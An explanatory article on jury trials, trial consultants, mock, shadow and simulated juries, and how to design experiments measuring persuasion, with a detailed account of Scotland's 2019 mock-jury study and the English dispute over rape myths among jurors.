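# Mock juries and trial consulting as a way to measure AI persuasion

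## Jury trials, trial consultants and the measurement of persuasion

A jury trial is a court case in which a group of ordinary citizens, usually between six and twelve, decides the facts. Lawyers for opposing sides try to persuade the jurors, and large sums of money or a defendant's liberty can depend on who succeeds. Psychologists have studied jurors as an audience since the 1950s, when researchers at the University of Chicago taped the discussions of mock juries. A mock jury is a group of people who hear a real or invented case, usually shortened, and give a verdict for research or trial preparation. Lawyers later began using mock juries to rehearse their cases, and paid advisers called trial consultants built a business running these rehearsals.

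Developers of AI models now face a similar measurement problem when they test how far a model can change what people think and decide. Can methods designed for juries improve those tests? And what rules apply to people who design persuasion for the courtroom, where judges have long had to decide how much of it to allow?

### The stages of a trial

Suppose a cyclist, Rivera, sues a courier company, Northgate, after one of its vans hit her at a junction at dusk. She says the driver ran a red light, while Northgate says she was riding without lights. This is a civil case, a dispute between parties over rights or money. Rivera is the plaintiff (the side that brings the claim) and Northgate is the defendant. In a criminal case, a government prosecutor takes the plaintiff's place.

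To choose a jury, the court calls in a panel of prospective jurors. In a process called voir dire, the judge, sometimes with the lawyers, asks them about ties to the parties and about prejudices that might affect their verdict. The *Handbook for Trial Jurors* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania describes two ways each side can then try to remove people. In a challenge for cause, a lawyer gives a reason to doubt a person's impartiality and the judge decides; there is no limit on the number. A peremptory challenge needs no reason, but each side has only a few, and the law restricts their use. In a federal trial for a serious crime that does not carry the death penalty, the defence has ten and the prosecution six. The federal appeals judge Rawlinson noted these numbers in an opinion and ranked peremptory challenges among a trial lawyer's most valuable weapons.

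Persuasion can begin during jury selection, before the jurors are sworn in. If Rivera's lawyer asks whether anyone would hesitate to award money for pain that no X-ray can show, the answers reveal bias, but the question also introduces a theme. Some judges also let lawyers make statements. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Jury Selection Procedure* for criminal cases before Judge J. Garvan Murtha, voir dire opens with a statement of up to five minutes from the lawyers on the facts they intend to prove.

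After the jurors take their oath, the lawyers preview the evidence in opening statements. Rivera's side then calls its witnesses, Northgate's side calls its own, and Rivera's side may call more in rebuttal. Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. Lawyers are not supposed to argue the case during testimony, so they persuade by choosing who testifies, in what order and with which diagrams, and by exposing weak points in the other side's testimony.

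Lawyers argue openly in their closing arguments, where they assemble the testimony into the version that suits their client. The South Carolina Judicial Branch tells jurors that the lawyers are trying to persuade them in these arguments, which are not evidence. The order of the closings may also matter. In a federal criminal trial, the prosecution speaks first and then again after the defence, according to *Federal Courts*, a teaching chart from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

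The judge then instructs the jury on the law, for instance on what Rivera must prove for Northgate to owe her money. The jurors withdraw for deliberation, the discussion in which they try to reach a joint verdict. Until then, they are not supposed to discuss the case, even with one another. During deliberation, only the other jurors can try to persuade a juror, because the lawyers can no longer address the jury. The verdict must be unanimous in a federal criminal case, and also in a civil case unless the court instructs otherwise.

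Few disputes reach a jury. Federal judges completed 1,048 civil and 1,508 criminal jury trials in fiscal 2025, down from 4,765 and 5,061 in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil and Criminal Trials Completed*. About three in every thousand federal civil cases that ended in 2025 (1,182 of 407,379) did so during or after a jury trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. State courts hold far more jury trials. The *2023 State-of-the-States Survey of Jury Improvement Efforts* (2023) estimates that they held 125,222 in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, down from 148,558 in 2007.

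Juries influence many cases they never hear. Cleary points out in *Scientific Jury Selection*, a history and critique of the practice, that parties decide whether to go to trial partly by predicting what a jury would do. If Northgate expects to lose two million dollars at trial, it will pay more to settle than if it expects to win. A good forecast of a verdict is therefore worth money even when the case settles, which explains much of what trial consultants do.

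### What trial consultants sell

A trial consultant is a paid adviser, often with training in psychology or communication, who helps a party select jurors, test arguments or prepare witnesses, though the first well-known ones worked unpaid. In 1972 the federal government tried the priest Philip Berrigan and six other opponents of the Vietnam War in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on charges including conspiracy to kidnap Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser. The sociologist Jay Schulman, the psychologist Richard Christie and several colleagues sympathised with the defendants and suspected that the government had picked Harrisburg for its conservatism. They surveyed local residents, identified the kinds of people most and least likely to favour the defence, and gave the defence lawyers a profile to use in voir dire.

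According to Cleary, the survey covered more than 1,000 residents and suggested that eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defence. In a radio discussion, MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974), Schulman and Christie gave a lower figure of 840 telephone interviews with people drawn from voter lists. The jury could not agree on the main charges. It convicted Berrigan on four counts and the nun Elizabeth McAlister on three, all for letters that broke a law against prison contraband, as the trial judge, Herman, recorded in *United States v. Ahmad*.

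The use of surveys and statistics to predict which jurors will favour a side became known as scientific jury selection, and the Harrisburg trial made its reputation. The trial is weak evidence that the method works, because nobody knows what a jury chosen in the ordinary way would have done, and the defence made other unusual choices, such as calling no witnesses. But the researchers had shown lawyers a service they could buy. They offered their help to other political defendants and in 1975 founded the National Jury Project, according to an abstract held by NCJRS, a US government library of research on crime and justice. Companies with large lawsuits soon became the main customers. In October 1982 twenty-four consultants met in Phoenix and founded what is now the American Society of Trial Consultants, which has more than 300 members.

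If Northgate hired a full-service firm, the work might go roughly as Lat describes in *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials* (2024). The firm would first survey people eligible for jury service in the area, perhaps thousands of them, about the issues in the case. It would then hold a mock trial lasting two to four days, with 50 to 100 paid local residents as the audience. Lawyers or consultants would present the main evidence and arguments while the mock jurors recorded their reactions on tablets. The mock jurors would then split into panels and deliberate for several hours, with jury instructions and a verdict form, and the consultants would watch through one-way glass or on a recording. The firm would use several panels because a single panel might simply follow one forceful member. If four panels have trouble with the same gap in the driver's story, the problem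 is probably in the story.

The findings affect which themes the lawyers stress, which witnesses they call and which prospective jurors they try to remove. Consultants also coach witnesses, and occasionally advise against coaching. A defence lawyer told Lat about a client who was charming in conversation but became stiff whenever anyone rehearsed him. The consultant had the lawyers stop after five minutes and put him on the stand unprepared, and the jury acquitted him. Help with jury selection made the trade famous, although the consultant Rich Matthews called selection "the least important thing we do, but the most public" in the ABA Journal's *Jury consultants are changing with the times*. That help now includes fast searches of prospective jurors' social media and public records.

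Trial consulting costs from tens of thousands of dollars for an exercise of a few days to millions for a firm that joins a case early and stays through a trial of several months, according to Lat. Working online is much cheaper. In figures that are now some years old, MIT Technology Review put a live mock jury at $50,000 to $150,000 and an online one at $5,000 to $20,000.

Cheaper research has allowed larger samples. *Jury consulting booms in the Carolinas* (Cox, 2026) reports that one South Carolina law firm has built six mock courtrooms and gathered data from 26,000 mock jurors, with 107 pieces of information from each juror's intake form alone. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reports that some law firms that represent injured people hire online mock juries of up to 1,200. Rabb's sources are insurers and defence lawyers, who blame this research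 for rising awards and have an interest in saying so. Strong demand shows that lawyers believe in the service, but it is much harder to establish whether it changes verdicts.

### Mock juries, shadow juries and simulated jurors

Rivera's case shows how the three substitutes for a jury differ. Two months before the trial, Northgate's consultant pays sixty residents to serve as a mock jury. They spend a day hearing a condensed version of the trial, with one lawyer arguing Rivera's side and another arguing Northgate's. The mock jury hears what the consultant expects the trial to contain, so its verdict will not reflect the change if Rivera's best witness later loses credibility under cross-examination.

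A shadow jury is a group of people who follow a real trial alongside the real jury and report or deliberate separately, with no power over the outcome. The consultant recruits people who resemble the actual jurors in age, sex, race and income, seats them in the public part of the courtroom, and has them leave whenever the jury leaves. Hsieh, in *Shadow juries*, quotes a consultant's price of $8,000 to $15,000 a week, though this figure is old. She also says that consultants take care to hide which side is paying, since shadow jurors who know tend to say what the client wants to hear.

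A simulated juror is a language model instructed to decide a case as a juror would. Northgate could give the case file to a hundred of them, each with a different invented age, occupation and history, and get their verdicts within minutes. Reeves and Yeykelis (2026), in *The Future of Litigation Research*, ran a similar demonstration for an audience of lawyers in Nashville. A human mock jury and 100 simulated jurors judged the same invented claim against a bar. The humans favoured the defendant by 7 to 4, and the most common result among juries assembled from the simulated jurors was 7 to 5 for the defendant. Agreement on a single case could easily be luck, however, and Yeykelis has an interest in the result because he runs the company that makes the software.

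Mock jurors and shadow jurors are human, but they know that nobody will pay damages or go to prison because of their decision. With simulated jurors, it is also unclear whether a model's reaction to an argument resembles a person's at all.

### What counts as a measurement of persuasion

Suppose 58 of 100 mock jurors find for Rivera after hearing her lawyer's new closing argument. That number does not measure how persuasive the closing was, because many of the 58 might have sided with her on the evidence alone. Persuading people means bringing them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so any measurement of persuasion needs a comparison with what they would have decided without the argument.

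Researchers cannot observe how the same person would decide both with and without hearing an argument, so they divide people at random into two groups, which makes the groups alike on average, and give the argument to only one. If *p*₁ is the share who find for Rivera with the new closing and *p*₀ is the share who do so without it, the estimated effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If 58 per cent of the first group and 46 per cent of the second find for her, the estimated effect is 12 percentage points in her favour.

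Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 26 points. With 600 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, which is one reason to use 1,200 mock jurors. The size of the effect also depends on what the second group heard, since a new closing argument may have a large effect compared with no closing argument but none compared with the lawyer's old one.

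A cheaper method is to ask the same people for their view before and after the argument, but asking for a first opinion may reduce the change in opinion the researcher wants to measure. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania warns jurors against making up their minds early, reasoning that people who have reached a preliminary conclusion hesitate to change it.

So far only Rivera's lawyer has spoken. This is a one-sided persuasion test, in which one persuader argues for a position and researchers measure the change in the listener's view. Many tests of AI persuasion take this form, with a model arguing to a person who hears no opponent. In an opposed-advocate test, two persuaders argue opposite sides before a third party who decides. The two designs can produce very different results for the same argument. If Northgate's closing wins back 10 of the 12 points, a one-sided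 test still shows a 12-point effect for Rivera's lawyer, but jurors who hear both lawyers end up only 2 points from where they would have been with no closings. The 12-point figure is relevant to a chatbot alone with a user, and the 2-point figure to a setting where someone will argue the other side.

Trials with opposing advocates can also measure persuadability, meaning how far the decision in the same case depends on who argues each side. Let *P*(A, B) be the share of mock jurors who find for Rivera when advocate A argues for her and advocate B argues for Northgate. The advocates then switch sides and argue the same evidence before a new group of jurors. The difference *P*(A, B) − *P*(B, A) shows how much the switch mattered. If 60 per cent of jurors find for Rivera when A represents her and 48 per cent do when B represents her, the difference is 12 points. A result near zero is ambiguous,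 since A and B may be equally skilled or the evidence may be so lopsided that skill makes no difference. A researcher has to repeat the test with two advocates of clearly unequal ability to find out which explanation is right.

These numbers don't measure how an advocate won. A could have gained the same 12 points by explaining the timing of the traffic lights more clearly than B did, or by misquoting a witness without anyone noticing. Misquoting the witness would be harmful manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them reasons and evidence. To tell clear explanation from manipulation, someone has to check what the advocate said against the facts. That is easier in a trial than in most conversations, because the testimony and exhibits form a fixed record that both sides and the researcher can consult.

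## How a mock-jury experiment is run

In 2018 researchers began studying whether Scotland's unusual jury rules affect verdicts. A Scottish criminal jury has 15 members, while most English-speaking countries use 12, and at the time eight votes were enough to convict. Jurors could also choose between two forms of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven", which had the same legal effect. The researchers could not ask real jurors how they had decided, because the Contempt of Court Act 1981 prohibits questions about their deliberations. They ran 64 mock juries instead, in the largest experiment of its kind in the UK. *Scottish jury research*, the report the Scottish Government published in 2019, describes the procedure in enough detail to serve as a model.

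### Writing a case that could go either way

A mock-jury experiment needs a case that divides people. If 95 per cent of mock jurors find for Rivera, the injured cyclist, even when her lawyer argues poorly, then a brilliant closing argument can add at most five percentage points and will look nearly useless. So researchers write ambiguous evidence, try it on a pilot group, and strengthen or weaken one side until the votes split.

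The Scottish team wrote two criminal cases. In one, a man accused of rape said the woman had consented. In the other, a man accused of assault said he had acted in self-defence. A judge, a sheriff (a judge in Scotland's lower courts) and two practising lawyers reviewed the scripts. The team then tested the cases on a small audience at live rehearsals and on eight pilot juries, and made minor changes. Even so, the cases leaned towards the defence. In the main experiment only a third of jurors favoured a guilty verdict before deliberation, and 51 of the 64 juries began with a majority for acquittal.

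Researchers can also base the mock trial on a real case. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, a recent study with 13 mock juries, used a reconstruction of a contested rape trial. A real case provides realistic evidence, but researchers have less freedom to adjust the balance of evidence between the two sides.

Choosing how to present the trial involves a similar trade-off. A written summary takes minutes to read and is easy to change, but it leaves out how a witness looks and sounds and cannot be used to test a lawyer's delivery. Live actors can show these things, but their performances vary from one jury to the next. Video gives every jury the same performance, and an editor can replace one passage without changing the rest. The Scottish team filmed its two trials at the High Court in Edinburgh, with a retired judge as the judge and actors in all the other roles. Each film ran for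 about an hour, which is long for a mock-jury study but still much shorter than a real trial.

### Recruiting jurors and assigning versions

Many academic studies use students because they are inexpensive and easy to recruit. Researchers disagree about how much this distorts the results, according to the Scottish Government's report, which cites a statistical review that found that it makes little difference. The Scottish team avoided the question by paying recruiters to find people eligible for jury service in Edinburgh and Glasgow, with quotas to match the adult population. Each participant received £50. The recruiters signed up more people than the juries needed, because a jury of 15 with two members missing would have spoiled the design. A total of 969 people watched a film, and 863 of them then deliberated, while the rest filled in a questionnaire and went home.

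The experimenter next prepares versions of the trial that differ in a single feature, such as the closing argument for Rivera, and randomly assigns the mock jurors to them. Commercial rehearsals often lack this step. One consultant told Lat that a firm might use a first exercise to develop themes and a second to refine them. If the second group favors the client more, the reason may be the refined themes or the different people in the group.

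An experiment can test several features at once if it uses every combination of them. The Scottish team varied jury size (12 or 15), the number of verdicts (two or three) and the voting rule (a simple majority or unanimity). With two trials, that made 16 combinations, and each was assigned four juries. This layout uses every jury in every comparison. The 32 juries of 12 can be compared with the 32 juries of 15, and the same 64 juries can be regrouped to compare unanimity with a simple majority. Within each trial, the films were identical until the last few minutes, when the judge explained which verdicts the jury could return and how many members had to agree.

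### Taking the votes

The Scottish sessions took place on eight Saturdays, with four juries in the morning and four in the afternoon. Jurors took the standard affirmation and watched their film. Before any discussion, they privately recorded which verdict they preferred and how confident they were in it. Only this first vote shows how each juror responded to the trial alone, because every later answer also reflects what the other jurors said. As with any before-and-after questioning, recording a first view may make jurors slower to change it, and real jurors don't fill in such a form.

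The researcher then started the recording equipment and left the room. Juries had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. If a jury under the unanimity rule had not agreed after 70 minutes, it watched another film in which the judge said that 10 votes out of 12, or 13 out of 15, would now be enough. A jury that had not reached a verdict after 90 minutes counted as hung. After the foreperson announced the verdict, jurors privately recorded their own views again, along with whether they had changed their minds and how influential they thought they had been. Two researchers, working separately, later watched each recording and noted who dominated the deliberation and who barely spoke.

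Time limits like these affect the results. Seven of the 32 juries under the unanimity rule hung, while typically under 1 per cent of real juries in England and Wales do. *Diverging Decisions?*, a recent study of 49 mock juries in a civil case, allowed only 30 minutes before a jury was declared hung.

### What each measure hides

The parties care about the verdict, but it is a crude measure because a juror who barely favours acquittal casts the same vote as one who is certain of it. A verdict can also differ from what jurors believe happened. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, a small study of four mock juries, 10 of the 13 jurors said they thought the defendant was guilty, yet two of the juries acquitted her. All three members of one acquitting jury believed she had done it but thought the evidence did not prove it.

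A group's verdict also hides how many of its members disagreed. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) analysed questionnaires asking nearly 3,500 jurors from real criminal trials what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". More than a third said they would have decided differently from their jury, counting those who would have reached a verdict when their jury hung. Some may have thought the question was about their view before deliberation, so the figure could overstate how many still disagreed at the end.

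Many researchers also ask jurors to rate the probability of guilt, say from 0 to 100. The rating picks up small changes that a vote misses. If an argument moves every juror from 50 to 60, the average rises by 10 points, but no vote changes if those jurors would convict only at 90. The rating alone does not reveal the threshold at which a juror would convict, and thresholds vary. The Scottish films included the standard instruction that proof beyond reasonable doubt is "less than certainty", but jurors still repeatedly told one another they had to be 100 per cent sure.

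In civil cases the jury may also award damages, and the average award can be misleading. Suppose six mock jurors would give Rivera nothing, nothing, $100,000, $100,000, $100,000 and $3 million. The median is $100,000, but the single $3 million award raises the average to $550,000. An average also combines two decisions, whether Northgate should pay and how much, and an argument might affect only one of them. The same dollar figure also means different things to different people, so *Diverging Decisions?* asked jurors to place their award on a scale from basically nothing to a high amount of money.

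Confidence ratings, often on a scale from 1 to 7, separate firm votes from weak ones. They are harder to interpret after deliberation, because agreement itself makes people confident. Among Scottish jurors whose jury reached a verdict, 87 per cent were confident in it under the unanimity rule and 76 per cent under the simple majority rule, according to the Scottish Government's additional tables. This comparison is skewed in favour of unanimity, because it excludes hung juries, which disagreed most and were all under the unanimity rule.

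### What the Scottish juries decided

Seven of the 64 juries convicted, 26 returned not guilty, 24 returned not proven and seven hung. The table gives the number of convictions for each version of the rules, with the share of individual jurors who favoured a guilty verdict before and after deliberation.

| Version | Juries that convicted (of 32) | Jurors for guilty, before | Jurors for guilty, after |
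|---|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts | 3 | 38% | 31% |
| Three verdicts | 4 | 28% | 22% |
| 12 jurors | 2 | 31% | 21% |
| 15 jurors | 5 | 34% | 30% |
| Simple majority | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 33% | 20% |

All of the differences in convictions could plausibly be due to chance, so none was statistically significant. Even six convictions against one was not enough, because 32 juries on each side is a small sample. The differences among individual jurors after deliberation were significant, because there were 863 jurors. The Scottish Government's report warns against reading these as changes in verdicts. Twelve jurors who have just argued with one another for an hour have also influenced each other's views, so an analysis that treats those views as independent will overstate its precision.

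The first votes avoid that problem and give the clearest result about the third verdict. Jurors who could choose "not proven" were 10 points less likely to favour a guilty verdict before they had spoken to anybody. Jury size and the voting rule made no difference at that stage. Both mattered during discussion, and the voting rule had the larger effect. The share of jurors favouring guilty did not change under a simple majority but fell by 13 points under unanimity. The most extreme result came from 12-person juries with three verdicts and a unanimity rule, where support for conviction fell from 23 per cent to 3 per cent.

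The Scottish Government's chapter on deliberation reports that, in the recordings, juries that had to be unanimous talked for an average of 54 minutes, compared with 37 for the others, but raised no more points about the evidence. Observers regularly saw jurors try and fail to speak in 13 of the 32 juries of 15, compared with two of the 32 juries of 12.

### The end of "not proven"

Critics had attacked the "not proven" verdict since at least 1846, and the experiment gave them data. When jurors could choose this third verdict, 26 of 32 juries acquitted, and 24 of those 26 chose "not proven". Judges gave jurors no definition of it, and the mock jurors disagreed about what it meant. Some wrongly thought the prosecution could retry a person after a "not proven" verdict but not after "not guilty". Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, who worked on the study, argue in *Beyond doubt* (2025) that jurors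 used the verdict as a compromise to finish deliberating early. They also relied on interviews with complainers (people who report being victims of a crime) whose cases had ended in a "not proven" verdict.

In 2023 the Scottish Government introduced a bill to abolish the verdict. Its *Policy memorandum* (2023) cited jurors' confusion in the experiment as a reason for abolition, and the trouble people had getting a chance to speak on larger juries as a reason to cut juries from 15 members to 12. Jurors who had only two verdicts to choose from had been more willing to convict, so the memorandum also proposed raising the majority needed for a conviction to two thirds, to protect the accused.

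Some lawyers objected to making law on this basis. Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, pointed out that in the rape trial three juries convicted when "not proven" was available and only one when it was not, the reverse of what the reformers expected. Four convictions are too few to support a conclusion. Individual jurors in the rape trial leaned the expected way, with 30 per cent favouring guilty under three verdicts and 37 per cent under two, but that gap was not statistically significant. The case for a safeguard therefore rested heavily on the assault trial, where the gap was significant.

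The government later dropped the proposed cut in jury size, according to Police Professional's *Pilot of single-judge trials for rape cases will 'not be pursued'*. The Scottish Parliament passed the rest on 17 September 2025 in the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*. Since 1 January 2026 new trials have had two verdicts, and at least 10 of 15 jurors must agree to convict, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because its juries decided by simple majority or unanimity. Chalmers and colleagues say that no experiment or foreign practice bears directly on the two-thirds rule. The same reforms allow more detailed research into jury deliberations, which may eventually reduce the need for mock juries in Scotland.

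### How deliberation changes an effect

If an argument wins over some individual jurors, its effect on verdicts depends mostly on what juries do when they start out divided. Usually the side with more votes at the start wins. In the Scottish experiment, 30 of the 32 juries under the simple majority rule returned the verdict that most of their members had favoured beforehand, but a jury that begins with enough votes for a verdict can return it without anyone changing their mind. The juries under the unanimity rule are a better test, and of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted.

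Studies of real juries have found the same tendency. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel wrote in *The American Jury* (1966) that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". Waters and Hans, who quote this line, think it goes too far. A fifth of the jurors they studied said that they first began to lean towards one side during deliberation.

A majority for conviction may be less likely to prevail than a majority for acquittal. Of six Scottish juries that began with a majority for guilty under the unanimity rule, one convicted and five hung. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) summarises laboratory research in which a jury that starts with at least two thirds on one side usually adopts that side's verdict, and a jury without such a majority generally acquits or hangs. But according to Waters and Hans, Devine and colleagues did not find the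 expected tilt towards leniency in actual juries.

Many mock juries start out favouring acquittal, so a shift towards leniency looks the same as a shift towards the majority view. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* the share of jurors for not guilty rose from 64 to 72 per cent, which fits either explanation. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* (2026), a pilot with 35 participants on Zoom, used a case that leaned towards guilty. Only six participants first said not guilty, and all six switched to guilty. The pilot could not establish whether the others had persuaded them or worn them down.

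The link between jurors' first votes and a jury's verdict can be written as a simple model. Psychologists use what they call a social decision scheme, a rule that gives the chance of each verdict for every possible starting split. The simplest version says that the initial majority always wins. Suppose that each of 12 jurors has a chance *p* of voting guilty at first, and that they vote independently, so that one juror's vote makes no difference to another's. The chance that at least seven start at guilty is then the sum of

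C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* jurors out of 12. With *p* = 0.5 the sum is 0.39. It is below one half because the jury splits six to six 23 per cent of the time. With *p* = 0.6 it is 0.67. An argument that makes each juror 10 points more likely to vote guilty has therefore made a guilty majority 28 points more likely.

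The gain depends heavily on where the jurors began. If the same argument raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance of a guilty majority goes from 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent, a gain of less than four points. Deliberation enlarges the effect in a close case and shrinks it in a lopsided one, so an experiment with a finely balanced case cannot give the size of an effect across ordinary trials. The decision scheme also matters. If a jury convicts only when at least eight of its 12 members favour guilty at the start, the move from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of conviction from 19.4 to 43.8 per cent, a gain of 24 points. If juries under a unanimity rule behave like the six Scottish ones that began at guilty, most of the gain would be hung juries instead of acquittals. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, ran many calculations of this kind to test whether groups are more biased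 than individuals, and concluded that there is no simple answer.

The assumption most likely to fail is that jurors vote independently. Jurors from one town may share an opinion of the local police, and jurors who chat before the first vote may influence one another. If all 12 always voted alike, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the chance of a guilty majority by the same 10 percentage points, with no enlargement. Real juries presumably fall between these extremes. In a mock-jury experiment, having jurors vote privately before any discussion brings the first ballot closer to independence.

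In the model, the outcome of discussion also depends only on how many jurors take each side, but jurors can correct each other's mistakes. In principle, a juror who remembers the testimony can correct a lawyer's misquotation of it. The Scottish recordings suggest that this safeguard is unreliable. In 14 juries, someone said that the accused had to prove his innocence, although the judge had expressly said otherwise. Other jurors challenged the claim in only eight of those juries.

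Experiments that compare people deciding alone with people deciding in groups have produced mixed results. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, 72 per cent of participants voted guilty in both conditions, but only 29 people decided alone, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* cites a statistical review in which expert testimony had much the same effect whether or not mock jurors deliberated. A researcher who wants to know how an argument affects verdicts therefore has to run the deliberations, which means recruiting 12 people for every verdict.

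## Whether mock jurors decide as real jurors do

A mock jury's verdict sends no one to prison, even when a researcher recruits 12 people for every verdict and gives them time to argue. Most mock-jury research is much less realistic than that. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, counted 113 jury simulations in the first 20 years of *Law and Human Behavior*, the main American journal of psychology and law. Students played the jurors in 65 per cent of them, 55 per cent presented the trial in writing, and only two used live actors. The share with student jurors was also rising, although video had become cheaper and critics had been complaining about realism since the 1970s. Their concern is external validity, or whether a result holds outside the experiment that produced it.

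### Students, written cases and solitary votes

Bornstein found 26 studies that put the same case to students and to other adults. Verdicts differed in only five, even though students are younger than most jurors and tend to be more liberal. In most of those five, the students acquitted more often or awarded more money, but in one they were less willing to accept a claim of self-defence. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that Bornstein and six colleagues published in 2017 was also reassuring about using students as mock jurors.

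Presenting a trial in writing also seems to have little effect on verdicts. Bornstein found 11 studies that compared ways of presenting a trial, and the choice changed verdicts in three of them. More realistic presentation produced more guilty verdicts in a stolen-vehicle case and one murder case, but fewer in another murder case. Because the direction varies, a researcher who has used a written summary can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points.

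These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a study that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. If students really were 10 percentage points more likely to acquit, an experiment with 100 students and 100 other adults would miss that gap about seven times in ten. Bornstein also found no experiment that varied the jurors and the medium independently, so nobody had tested the comparison critics care about, between students reading a summary and ordinary adults watching a trial.

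Many researchers also skip deliberation. Kalven and Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* that jurors' first votes usually predict the verdict. According to *The American Jury at Twenty-Five Years* (1991), a retrospective on the book, psychologists in the late 1980s typically cited this finding to justify studying individuals instead of groups. But the finding doesn't show what jurors say to one another, or whether a bad argument still persuades them after discussion. Student juries can also behave differently as groups even when their members vote like other jurors. In an experiment that Bornstein describes, juries of students convicted as often as juries of local residents when they reached a verdict, but they were less likely to hang.

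### Decisions without consequences

Researchers can make a mock trial more realistic by replacing students with local residents and a summary with a film, but they can't easily give mock jurors the power to send someone to prison. Psychologists have instead compared people who think their decision matters with people who know it doesn't. The results conflict, according to Chalmers, Leverick and Munro's (2021) survey of this literature, *Why the Jury Is, and Should Still be, Out on Rape Deliberation*. Wilson and Donnerstein (1977) found that people were more lenient when nothing was at stake, while Kerr and colleagues (1979) found no difference.

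Mock jurors may also err in the opposite direction. Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, cites historical evidence that jurors want stronger proof when the punishment is more severe. If so, mock jurors should convict too readily, because their verdicts punish nobody. The two effects might cancel out in some cases but not in others. This seems to me the least settled of the four threats, and the one better funding does least to fix.

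The most direct check is to compare a shadow jury's verdict with the real jury's. Researchers at Oxford did this in 30 trials in the early 1970s, and the two juries disagreed in a quarter of them. Two real juries hearing the same trial would also sometimes disagree, and nobody knows how often, so this figure doesn't measure how much it matters that a real jury's verdict has consequences.

### The dispute over rape trials

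In England and Wales, whether mock jurors resemble real ones has become a public policy dispute. It concerns rape myths, which are false beliefs about sexual violence, such as that a real victim always reports the crime promptly. If many jurors hold these beliefs, guilty men may be acquitted, and judges may need to instruct jurors differently or keep some evidence from them. Mock-jury researchers had concluded that the beliefs influence deliberations. Cheryl Thomas, who directs the Jury Project at University College London, then got permission to ask real jurors about them.

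In 2018 and 2019, Thomas surveyed 771 people from 65 juries, covering all kinds of cases, immediately after their verdicts. Of those she approached, 99 per cent took part. Jurors marked statements "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", and only 3 per cent agreed that a rape probably didn't happen if the victim had no bruises or marks. Thomas concluded in *The 21st Century Jury* (2020) that earlier claims of widespread juror bias in rape cases were "not valid". Irish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* reported that such claims had "no basis in empirical fact". Thomas attributed the difference to earlier studies' use of volunteers. In her data, 87 per cent of real jurors would rather not have been called, whereas all mock jurors choose to take part.

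Chalmers and colleagues disagreed, citing their Scottish experiment among others. In its filmed rape trial, the woman waited 40 minutes before calling the police. The judge told jurors that there can be good reasons for delay, but in 13 of the 32 juries somebody still raised her delay as a concern. In 19, somebody suggested that false allegations of rape are common. Three earlier English studies, with 617 mock jurors in total, had recorded similar remarks.

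Chalmers and colleagues made several objections to Thomas's conclusion:

- Thomas changed three things at once: the people, the questions and the available answers. Had she given real jurors a questionnaire that earlier researchers had used on volunteers, a difference in the results would have pointed to the jurors. As it is, any of the three could explain it.
- People tend to give respectable answers to sensitive questions, and these jurors were in a court building, answering a researcher with official permission, minutes after a verdict they might want to defend. The three-way scale made this worse, because a juror who half believed a statement couldn't choose "somewhat agree".
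- Volunteers for mock juries are eligible for jury service and may be summoned next month. Research on people who volunteer for studies of sexual attitudes suggests that they hold *less* traditional views than average, so self-selection should have made mock jurors look better.
- Many jurors were unsure. While 12 per cent agreed that many women who claim rape had consented and later regretted it, another 47 per cent did not know.

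The last objection matters because an English jury can convict by 10 votes to 2, so three jurors can block a conviction. Thomas calculated that believers in rape myths amount to less than one person per jury, but 27 per cent of her jurors either agreed that it is difficult to believe an allegation that was not reported immediately or were unsure. If juries are drawn at random from a population in which 27 per cent give one of those answers, about two thirds of juries will include at least three such people. However, someone who is unsure about a statement on a form may well not vote to acquit because of it.

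Chalmers and colleagues' evidence has gaps too. They found that at least one person made the claim in 19 of 32 juries, but this doesn't show that the claim changed a vote. Ross points out that other jurors in the Scottish experiment often challenged rape myths, and that the researchers used only one rape case. He is harsher about the statistical studies behind a review that the Scottish Government relied on. Of the 28 studies the review cited on whether people who accept rape myths are more reluctant to convict, 25 found that they are, but participants deliberated in only two of the 28.

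The best evidence that real jurors make such remarks too comes from New Zealand, where researchers may interview jurors about their discussions. English law prohibits such interviews. Tinsley, Baylis and Young analysed interviews with 121 jurors from 18 trials for sexual violence. In 10 of the trials, they found at least some sign of jurors blaming the complainant for things such as her clothing, drinking or sexual history. They could not say how much this affected the verdicts.

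Thomas later examined all 68,863 verdicts that juries in England and Wales reached on rape charges from 2007 to 2021. The conviction rate rose from 55 to 75 per cent, according to FLAC's *UK juries convict defendants of rape more often than they acquit*. These figures make it hard to argue that juries routinely refuse to convict, but they can't show whether myths influence the remaining acquittals, because prosecutors choose which cases reach a jury and may drop those they expect jurors to doubt.

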